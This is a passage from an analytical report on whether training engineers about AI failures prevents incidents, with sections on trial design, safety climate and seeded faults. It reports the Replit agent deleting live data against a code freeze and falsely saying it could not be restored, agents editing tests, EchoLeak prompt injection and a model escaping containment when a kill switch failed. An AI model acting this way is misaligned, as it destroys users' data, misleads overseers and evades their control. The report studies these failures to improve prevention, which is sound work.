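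The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the restore function covers database changes.

A trained engineer would not have relied on instructions in capital letters and would have checked what the agent could change. It could change live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr wrote that "we never thought" they would be the same. Some Replit users had known this since at least January and had connected a separate database of their own, so a customer could have avoided the loss.

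Lemkin was more doubtful that knowledge would have helped. He told Fortune that "the same things would have happened" if he had known how often AI gives false answers, but that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. On his account, training would have shortened the incident without preventing it. He was talking about false answers, though, and he might have made a backup first if he had known that agents ignore instructions.

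Replit's engineers had the best chance of preventing the deletion, because they designed the shared database. Programmers have long kept test data apart from live data, and this precaution is more important when an agent acts on its own. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating test and live databases and restricting the agent to the test database by default. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

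### Predictions in a changing market

People often cite Zillow, an American property company, as a warning about distribution shift. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes. Michigan Public (2021) reported that in the third quarter of 2021 the business bought 9,680 homes, sold only 3,032, and lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get back. Zillow closed the business and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff.

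When Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing Zillow Offers, it blamed "unpredictability in forecasting home prices". This could mean that its model failed in unfamiliar conditions or that no model could have predicted the market. A model trained on calmer years could easily have gone wrong when house prices soared during the pandemic. A month before the announcement, the company had paused purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*. Managers may also simply have chosen to buy too many homes.

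If the model was at fault, Zillow might not have found out for months, because a company learns whether it overpaid for a home only when it resells it. Zillow was buying about 105 homes a day that quarter, so an error that took 60 days to show up would have affected some 6,300 purchases. An engineer who knew about distribution shift could have looked for faster evidence, such as by comparing each week's predictions with recent sales of similar homes nearby. The engineer would still have needed an executive to slow the buying, and nothing Zillow published shows whether anyone asked for that.

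Huyen tells a less famous story in which staff noticed the failure. Consultants built a model that predicted how much of each grocery item a company should order. About a year after it went into use, its predictions were too high for some items and too low for others. The inventory team spotted the patterns and corrected the predictions by hand, but nobody at the company could update the model, and it eventually became too inaccurate to use. A course for the inventory team would not have helped much, though a maintenance contract might have. Huyen heard the story from an unnamed executive, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

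Learning the term "distribution shift" can also lead an engineer to mistake a bug for a change in the outside world. Huyen warns that much of what looks like such a change comes from internal mistakes, such as code that fills in missing values wrongly or a team deploying the wrong version of a model. In the email sorter example, a sudden run of six-word messages might mean that customers like the new app, or that a bug is cutting off everything after the sixth word. A good course would teach engineers to check for the bug first.

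### Failures that never get a postmortem

Companies have the most reason to publish a postmortem when customers have already seen the damage. When an engineer spots a bad permission and removes it before it causes harm, nobody writes a public account. Suppose a company's engineers make 100 serious mistakes in a year, catch 70 before release and publish postmortems on three of the rest. A reader would see three failures and no successes, and couldn't tell if a course had raised the number caught from 50 to 70. These cases therefore can't show that training fails, but they can show which kinds of failure it would have had to prevent.

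Hindsight distorts them in the other direction, by making the warning signs look clearer than they were. The GPT-4o testers' unease stands out because the launch went badly. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and has not reported how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. If they had felt that way about three good updates, a rule that any unease blocks a launch would have stopped those three along with the bad one. A course that uses these cases has the same problem, because students who already know the ending will find the warning sign easy to spot.

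A newer study counting causes across many AI incidents would help, but no equivalent of Google's review seems to exist for AI agents. Ezell and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to public incident databases, which depend on voluntary reports that usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Without this material, investigators may not be able to tell why a prompt injection succeeded.

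Ezell and colleagues propose a way to investigate agent incidents, but they don't count them. Investigators would look for problems in how developers built the system, in the task, tools and information it had, and in how the agent understood its situation and made decisions. They would need activity logs and details of the agent's tools. To judge whether a course on AI failures could have helped prevent an incident, they would also have to ask what the engineers saw, knew and had permission to stop. Aviation investigators already use a scheme that covers supervision and the wider organisation as well as the final error.

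Even an accurate count of failures by cause might be a poor guide to what a course should teach. Surfing Complexity's *The error term isn't Pareto distributed* (2024) questions the common assumption that a few causes produce most incidents. If incidents are instead spread across many causes, a course on last year's five most common ones would prevent fewer of next year's failures than its designers expect.

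### The link that failed in each case

The ratings below are judgements based on published accounts, and most of the failures had more than one cause. "Chance" means the likelihood that a trained non-specialist engineer would have prevented or shortened the failure.

| Main link that failed | Case | Why | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Claude's infrastructure bugs, 2025 | Tests missed the decline, and privacy rules limited what engineers could read | Low |
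| Opportunity | Zillow, 2021 | Executives controlled the buying, and the exact cause is unclear | Unknown |
| Recognition | Claude Code's memory bug, 2026 | Reviewers missed an ordinary programming mistake | Low |
| Recognition | Claude Code's instruction to write less, 2026 | Staff did not test broadly enough to see the harm | Moderate |
| Recognition | Replit, 2025 | The customer did not know that test and live data shared a database | High for Replit's engineers, moderate for a customer's |
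| Action | GPT-4o, 2025 | Testers felt uneasy, but OpenAI trusted its favourable numbers | Moderate, if the engineer had measured the problem |
| Effect | EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft had built protections, and the attack got past them | Low for preventing it, moderate for limiting the damage |
| Effect | Grocery forecasts, undated | Staff corrected the predictions by hand but could not update the model | Low |

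## Is knowledge what is missing, or time and authority?

GPT-4o's testers and the grocery company's inventory team both noticed that something was wrong but could not do much about it. Some people think this is typical, and that engineers often know enough to spot a problem but lack the time to look into it, the standing to be listened to, or any incentive to miss a deadline over a suspicion.

If so, a course could teach engineers a lot and still prevent few incidents. In the earlier invented example, half of the engineers who recognised a problem acted on it, and the course averted about 2.4 incidents. If only one in ten acted, it would avert about 0.5.

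### What people leaving OpenAI have said

In October 2026 David Robinson published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks is needed.

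Robinson did not blame his former colleagues, who he said "try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. So the knowledge he thinks is missing is how to run a dangerous operation, which a course on prompt injection would not supply. He also warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, and no course can teach the parts of alignment that researchers don't yet understand.

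OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model because the model failed the company's own safety tests, which supports its first claim. But a company can hold back its most worrying model and still give staff too little time to examine the others.

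Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, had made a similar complaint to Robinson's when he resigned in May 2024, saying that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Two well-placed people made much the same complaint more than two years apart, which gives it some weight. However, both worked on safety, and people who think their employer neglects safety are more likely to quit over it and say so in public than colleagues who are comfortable with the pace. Neither man's reported remarks include a count of warnings that staff dropped for lack of time, and neither man can tell us whether a slower schedule would have prevented a particular incident. Their testimony is good evidence that some senior safety staff felt this pressure, but weak evidence of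 how much harm it did. It is even weaker evidence about an engineer at an online shop, who may face equally tight deadlines but has different managers and much less dangerous software.

The Hugging Face incident also gives some support to both explanations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests some staff already knew about the pattern. But the coalition also writes that when a team saw the agents' message board in May, the significance "wasn't understood at the time", which seems to point to a lack of knowledge.

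### How outsiders grade the labs

The broadest outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The other five received a D− or an F. Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in the previous edition, which covered eight companies, were above a C.

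Only part of the index concerns whether staff can act on what they know. Its governance and accountability section includes an indicator of whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, which the experts judged from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence. For the whole section, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The experts thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An engineer at such a company could know the policy well and still not report a concern.

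In the index, the institute also questioned who can stop a launch. It still could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

These grades are a rough guide to safety culture. The institute sent its questionnaire to companies, not to their staff. Only five of the nine answered, and it could not verify their answers. It acknowledges that by concentrating on practices it can document, it "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". A lab might score well for excellent policies that everybody ignores, and would get little credit if its engineers routinely stopped each other's bad ideas informally. The evidence also predates OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

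Some evidence on authority is favourable. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, calls this encouraging but points out that the committee consists of part-time board members and has no publicly known staff of its own. The testimony shows that people at the top can delay a launch, but not whether an engineer three levels down could, or whether the engineer's doubts would reach the committee.

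### A company that doubled its output

The evidence about time is much better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer per month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

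Total changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Measure | Earlier | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
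| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change, because the company was also producing far more code. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end of the period, there were 310 changes for every 100 made earlier, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before. The number of changes that someone commented on also rose, from about 39 to 65, but the total number of changes grew much faster.

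Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. After the target was announced, they also received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The decline in human review therefore looks more like a shortage of time than a failure to take AI's mistakes seriously. Part of the decline also came from a management decision, late in the study, to let some changes through on automated approval.

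Incentives probably mattered too. The company measured success by merged changes, so a reviewer who spent an hour finding a bad change lowered the count both by blocking it and by writing no code in that hour. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

Public code shows a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused most of it. Among "fleet operators",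 apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. However, their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written changes. If a few people account for most of the unreviewed code, a company could deal with them directly instead of training everyone.

### Does it matter that people review less?

A course that teaches careful review can help only with changes that somebody reviews carefully. Suppose it enables reviewers to catch 15 more of every 100 bad changes, but only when they read closely enough to write a comment. If they comment on 39% of changes, the course catches about six more bad changes in every 100. If they comment on 21%, it catches about three. The course and the engineers are the same in both cases, but the benefit has fallen by almost half. (These figures are only illustrative, since some people read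 a change closely and have nothing to say about it.)

One objection is that the code doesn't seem to have got worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

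One possible explanation is that automated review replaced human review without much loss. Another is that human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to a reversal, in which case teaching them to review better might not help much. Both explanations weaken the case for a course on careful reading.

But people reverse a change only after they notice that something is wrong, and they may not notice if an agent has rewritten the test. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The number of reversals per developer also rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level. Reversals fell as a share of changes only because the number of changes grew faster, but customers are affected by the total number of faults. The study therefore makes a sudden, large increase in obvious mistakes unlikely, but it doesn't show whether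 the hidden failures that a course would cover became more common.

The shortage of time is another reason to teach specific checks instead of general distrust, since an engineer can look for edited tests and new permissions in the first 30 seconds. But learning these checks also takes time. He and colleagues cite research by Miller and colleagues on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which a company undermines the gains it wants from AI by demanding more without giving staff time to build their skills. A course that engineers have to fit around an unchanged output target could easily fail for the same reason.

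### Safety climate and accidents

Other industries have decades of research on how management pressure affects safety. *Safety climate* is employees' shared view of how much their employer really values safety, especially when it conflicts with getting work done. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire and compare the answers with injury records.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined many such studies in *Workplace Safety*. Of the factors they examined, the safety climate of a work group had the strongest relationship with accidents and injuries. Groups with a better climate tended to have fewer of them, with a correlation of about −0.39. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 63% of the groups with an above-average climate would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The other 37% or so would have more injuries than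 average despite their good climate.

The same analysis also supports teaching. How safely workers behaved was more closely related to their knowledge of safety and their motivation than to climate, though the difference was small. Climate was more closely related to injuries, plausibly because injuries also depend on staffing, schedules and equipment. Managers control these, and workers presumably consider them when judging how much their employer cares.

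However, accidents can also affect the climate. Someone who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably rate the company's safety lower. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that measured climate first from studies that measured injuries first. The correlation between an organisation's climate and later injuries was about −0.24, while that between injuries and later climate was about −0.29. So injuries predicted climate slightly better than the reverse, and a survey that measures both at once will mix the two effects.

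Measuring safety climate before injuries occur doesn't prove that a good climate prevents them, either. A factory with old machines may have both unhappy workers and more injuries year after year. Among the parts of safety climate that Beus and colleagues compared, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. This fits the view that authority matters, but it is only a correlation.

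An AI company that surveyed its engineers would also face the reporting problem that makes courses hard to judge, because a team that feels safe speaking up may report more incidents than a team that is afraid to.

### Teaching people to speak up

Supporters of training can reply that knowledge and authority are less separate than this debate suggests, because a course can also teach people how to challenge a decision and teach their managers to expect such challenges.

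Airlines came to this idea after several crashes. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew near Portland, Oregon, worked on a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel, and ten people died. US investigators concluded that the captain had not responded properly to the low fuel. They also concluded that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how serious it was or not managed to get their concern across to him. Even with a cockpit recording, the investigators could not say for certain which.

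Airlines then developed *crew resource management*, in which junior crew members practise raising concerns and captains practise asking for them. It is now standard in commercial aviation, and flying has become much safer, but aircraft, navigation and air traffic control have also improved. *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation and other dangerous industries. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not determine whether the training had made organisations safer. Fatal crashes are so rare that an airline could hardly measure a course's effect on them.

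Hospitals have more deaths to count. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues studied a team-training programme for surgical staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff learned to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and teams began holding checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. The programme included a one-day session and a year of follow-up coaching.

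In the 74 hospitals that had the training, annual surgical deaths fell by 18%, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations. In 34 hospitals that had not yet had it, they fell by 7%, from 15 to 14. Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme. These results are encouraging, and they measure harm instead of quiz scores. But the study did not assign hospitals at random, and the trained hospitals had more room to improve because they started with a higher death rate. Both groups ended at the same rate. Much of the improvement may also have come from the briefings and checklists, as it may have come from the prompt template for Kharma's twelve developers.

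A randomised trial was less encouraging. Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care in Labor and Delivery*, assigned 15 hospitals either to train their maternity staff in teamwork or to carry on as before. Across 28,536 deliveries, the training made no significant difference to the rate of adverse outcomes, although the margin of error was wide enough that there could have been a worthwhile benefit. Trained teams did start emergency caesareans sooner, about 21 minutes after the decision, compared with 33 for untrained teams. Perhaps speed improved because it is closer to what the training taught.

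In *Saving Lives*, Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016) combined the wider research on team training in health care. They found improvements in staff learning, behaviour at work, and results for organisations and patients, with average effects of 0.37 to 0.89 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Many of the underlying studies compared the same staff before and after training, without a control group, so the true effects may be smaller. Even so, these results are better than those for phishing training, and the difference may well come from how people learn. Surgical teams train together, practise what they will say, and use it in a briefing the next morning.

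A company could do something similar for AI failures at little extra cost. In a practice session, an engineer might show a product manager a bad result from a sycophancy test the day before a simulated launch, and the manager would have to decide whether to delay. If managers skip the session, the engineers may get better at raising concerns, but the managers will still have strong reasons to launch on time.

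## How a company could test its own training

The easiest ways for a company to judge whether a course worked are to count how many engineers finished it, look at their quiz scores and check whether incidents fell the following year. Completion rates and quiz scores are poor guides to behaviour, as the phishing trials showed. A fall in incidents can also easily mislead, even though it seems like better evidence because incidents involve actual harm.

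### Why before-and-after counts mislead

Comparing incident counts from the years before and after a course is unreliable because too much else changes. At the company that doubled its engineers' output, the total number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If a constant share of changes caused incidents, a course that prevented a third of those incidents would still have left the company with about twice as many as before. Luck can also make a course look effective. A company that averages 10 incidents a year may order a course after an unlucky year with 16. It should expect about 10 the next year, a fall of 38%, even if the course has no effect.

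Training can also change how many incidents people report. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* compared medical residents who were offered a safety course with a control group. Reports from residents at the hospital with the course rose from 19 in the eight months before it to 44 in the eight months after it started, and stayed near that level for another eight months. The control group's reporting did not change. *Improving Incident Reporting in a Hospital-Based Radiation Oncology Department* describes a cancer department where reports rose from 1.8 to 9.3 a month during a team training programme that later included a new reporting system. Better recognition of errors may explain part of that rise.

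Anyone who treated reports as a measure of danger would have concluded that both programmes did harm. Government regulators in England used such reports to assess hospitals (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*). A company testing a course should therefore rely as far as possible on events it can detect without anyone reporting them, such as emergency rollbacks and blocked attempts to open forbidden files.

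### Train half the teams first

A fairer test is to train half the teams now, chosen at random by a computer, and the rest a year later. A new model or a tighter deadline then affects both halves, and every team eventually gets the training. The San Diego phishing trial is a good example to follow because it used random groups, untrained controls and a sample size calculated in advance.

The company should assign whole teams either to take the course or to go without it, because engineers talk to their teammates and review each other's code. At the hospital with the safety course, doctors who had not attended it also reported more incidents. If half of each team took a course on AI failures, the other half would probably learn some of the material from them, and the course would look less effective than it was.

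Medical researchers often stagger the start of a programme this way. In the trial described in *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure*, a computer set the order in which groups of maternity centres received the device. The centres learned their start date only two months ahead, which left time to arrange training. The researchers also made sure that centres with many emergencies did not cluster at one end of the order. A company could likewise avoid clustering the teams whose agents have the most access.

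The people who decide what counts as an incident, and how serious it was, should not know which teams have had the course. Somebody else should first remove team names and any mention of the training from the records. Job titles should be removed too, because they can bias reviewers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft in which 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under different labels. They rated the code as worse, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as the work of a junior author.

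### A third group that gets only a reminder

The trial also needs a third group of teams that get only a checklist, a reminder or a safe default, such as an automatic block on changes to expected answers. Even if the course works better than no training, it would be unnecessary if a one-line reminder worked as well.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that code reviewers noticed security flaws far more often when asked to look for them. The researchers planted two flaws in a piece of code and randomly divided 150 people, most of them working developers, into four groups to review it. Of the 33 who got no instructions about security, 3% noticed that the program wrote passwords to an error log, and 21% noticed that it used MD5, an outdated hashing method. In the other three groups, which were asked to look for security problems, about 46% noticed the password flaw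 and about 62% noticed the use of MD5. Two of those groups also had a checklist, which made no significant difference, even when it covered only points relevant to that code.

The reminder came minutes before the review, so its effect could fade once people had seen it many times. Knowledge also mattered. Reviewers who were told to look for security problems and still missed the MD5 flaw mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, so a course might help them where a reminder did not.

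### How many teams it takes to count incidents

*The rates in the calculations that follow are invented.* Suppose each team has an average of 0.5 incidents a year, and the course reduces that to 0.4. A standard formula, which the researchers behind *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children* used to plan their trial in Ethiopia, gives the amount of observation that each group needs:

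7.84 × (0.5 + 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 706 team-years

A team-year is one team observed for one year. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, and depends on how sure the company wants to be. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless course would produce a "significant" difference one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the assumed effect if the course has it.

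The sum of the two rates, 0.5 + 0.4, allows for luck, since the number of incidents varies by chance even when nothing else changes. The 0.1 is the difference the company hopes to detect. Because the formula divides by its square, small effects require enormous trials:

| Incidents per team per year | Team-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Fall from 0.5 to 0.25 | 95 |
| Fall from 0.5 to 0.4 | 706 |
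| Fall from 0.5 to 0.45 | 2,980 |

A company with 1,000 engineers in teams of eight has 125 teams, or about 62 in each of two groups. It would need more than 11 years to detect the fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and by then the models covered in the course would no longer be in use.

In practice the problem is worse, because some teams do riskier work than others. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives a version of the formula that allows for this. If the standard deviation of the teams' underlying incident rates is half their average, a one-year trial needs about 787 teams in each group. With only 62, no trial would be long enough, because extra years even out luck but not lasting differences between teams. Adjusting for each team's earlier record would help, as would pooling teams from a dozen or more companies of this size,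 if the companies could agree on what counts as an incident.

### Planting harmless faults

Incidents will be too rare at most companies to test the training, so a company could also use seeded faults, which are harmless errors planted to see whether people notice them. One example is a change described as a fix to a date function that only alters the expected answer in the test.

If untrained teams catch 40% of such faults and trained teams catch 50%, the number of faults needed in each group is:

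7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

The 7.84 and the 0.1² have the same meaning as before. The terms in the brackets again allow for luck, and each is the share of faults that one group catches times the share it misses.

This would be enough if every fault went to a different team, but teammates share habits, so ten faults in one team provide less information than ten faults in ten teams. How much less depends on the within-team correlation, which is 0 when results are independent and 1 when each team catches either all its faults or none, so that ten faults provide no more information than one. With ten faults per team and a correlation of 0.05, the company has to multiply the number of faults by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. Each group then needs about 557 faults, or 56 teams, which the company with 125 teams could manage.

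The company does not have enough teams for a third group of that size, but it could plant more faults per team. With 20 faults per team, the multiplier rises to 1.95 and each group needs about 749 faults, but that takes only 38 teams per group, or 114 for three groups.

A trial of that size could show whether the course or the reminder beats doing nothing by 10 points, but it would probably be too small to show which of the two works better. If the reminder raised detection to 45% and the course to 50%, the company would need about 150 teams in each group to detect the difference. Making several comparisons also increases the risk of a false result. For this reason, Ho and colleagues raised the minimum size of each group in their plan from 2,095 people to 2,693.

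### Who already plants faults

The Microsoft experiment shows that a large company can run this kind of test quickly. Engineers completed 1,788 reviews in four weeks, using four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty code, so Butler and colleagues began to require at least one comment per review. That suited a study of bias, but a company testing a course should leave comments optional so that it can measure how often engineers silently approve a bad change. It also needs some changes with no fault, like the fourth piece of code, to count false alarms.

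Google uses artificial faults on a much larger scale, but to evaluate software tests rather than people. Its system makes small changes to new code and checks whether the existing tests fail. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), the engineer who wrote the code and its reviewers see a selection of the faults that the tests missed. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that the system had shown engineers 2 million of these faults. A company could adapt this kind of system to generate seeded faults, as long as it didn't label them.

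Airports offer the closest example of testing people at work. Many countries require airports to use software that inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners learn at once if the threat they spotted was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Engineers might likewise learn to recognise planted changes by their style.

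Planting faults also changes how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes. People miss more targets when targets are rare, but adding extra trials with a known target helped the students find more of the real ones. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind planted more often. All teams in a company's trial should therefore get the same faults at the same rate. Even then, their detection rates will probably be higher than in ordinary work, where bad changes are rarer.

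The planted faults must also be hard to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time. When the bugs broke a convention of a particular field, such as how insurers calculate part of a year's premium, AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of them. A company that already uses automated review should run it first and plant only the faults it misses. It should also score serious faults separately. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones.

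A company could base seeded faults on its own past incidents, leaving out any that the course uses as examples. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, which tested a new monitor by replaying situations in which a model had previously misbehaved.

### Consent and containment

University of Minnesota researchers tested the reviewers of Linux, the open-source operating system, by sending them flawed changes without the maintainers' consent, according to ITPro's *Security researchers criticised for project that deliberately added vulnerabilities to Linux*. The Linux project banned the university from contributing, PortSwigger's *University of Minnesota banned from Linux kernel contributions* reported.

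A company should tell its engineers that it will plant faults, but not when or where. Staff at the San Diego hospital knew they would receive fake emails, and the hospital assured them that their results would not affect their jobs. The company should also keep a list of every planted fault and have software block each one from release, even if a reviewer approves it.

### Failures that nobody thought to plant

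A seeded fault can only represent a failure that somebody has already imagined. When OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long tasks, it saw kinds of failure that its tests had not covered, and paused access. Becker's results suggest that practice on familiar faults might do little to help engineers with unfamiliar ones. The company can check this to some extent by seeding a few types of fault that the course never mentions.

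Seeded faults also can't show whether an engineer would stop a launch, because an engineer gives up almost nothing by commenting on a code change. A drill comes closer to testing this. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a company-wide exercise that Google runs every year to prepare for disasters. According to *Game Days* (2014), a set of lecture notes on that article, the exercises are expensive and have caused real outages and lost revenue. OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for "safety drills" in the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

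For AI failures, the organisers could stage a practice launch with a worrying test result, and record whether anyone stops it and how long that takes. Most of the delay is likely to come from people deciding whether to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt a model's output in 35 seconds, but that time starts only once somebody decides to do so. A drill should also test the equipment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that a stop mechanism failed during a real escape in September. People who know that a launch is only practice risk nothing by stopping it, so even a good drill will probably overstate how willing they would be to stop a real one.

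### How long to follow up, and what it costs

Because people forget security courses quickly, a test in the first week would make almost any course look effective. The company should spread the faults over a full year and compare the groups month by month. The late teams have to stay untrained for that year so that the early teams can be compared with them. If the course seems to be working, managers will be tempted to train everyone sooner, so they should agree on the timetable before they see any results.

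Engineers' hours are the easiest measure of what the training requires. A one-day course for 1,000 engineers would take 8,000 hours. If it cut incidents from 0.5 to 0.4 per team over a year, the 125 teams would have 12.5 fewer incidents, and averting each one would take 640 hours of training. If forgetting left only a fifth of that benefit, averting each incident would take 3,200 hours. One extra false alarm per team per month, at two hours each, would add 3,000 hours a year.

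The company should also work out what the course adds to the shorter briefing on warning signs. Suppose the 250-hour briefing would prevent five of those 12.5 incidents. The course would then take another 7,750 hours to prevent 7.5 more, or about 1,030 hours per incident, compared with 50 for the briefing.

A trial with seeded faults measures only how many faults reviewers catch. To get these figures, the company also has to estimate how many real faults of that kind reach its reviewers, and how many of the missed ones do harm. If 200 reach them in a year and one in ten of the missed ones causes an incident, a 10-percentage-point gain in detection would catch 20 more faults and avert two incidents. At 8,000 hours for the course, that is 4,000 hours per incident averted, or roughly two years of one engineer's work.
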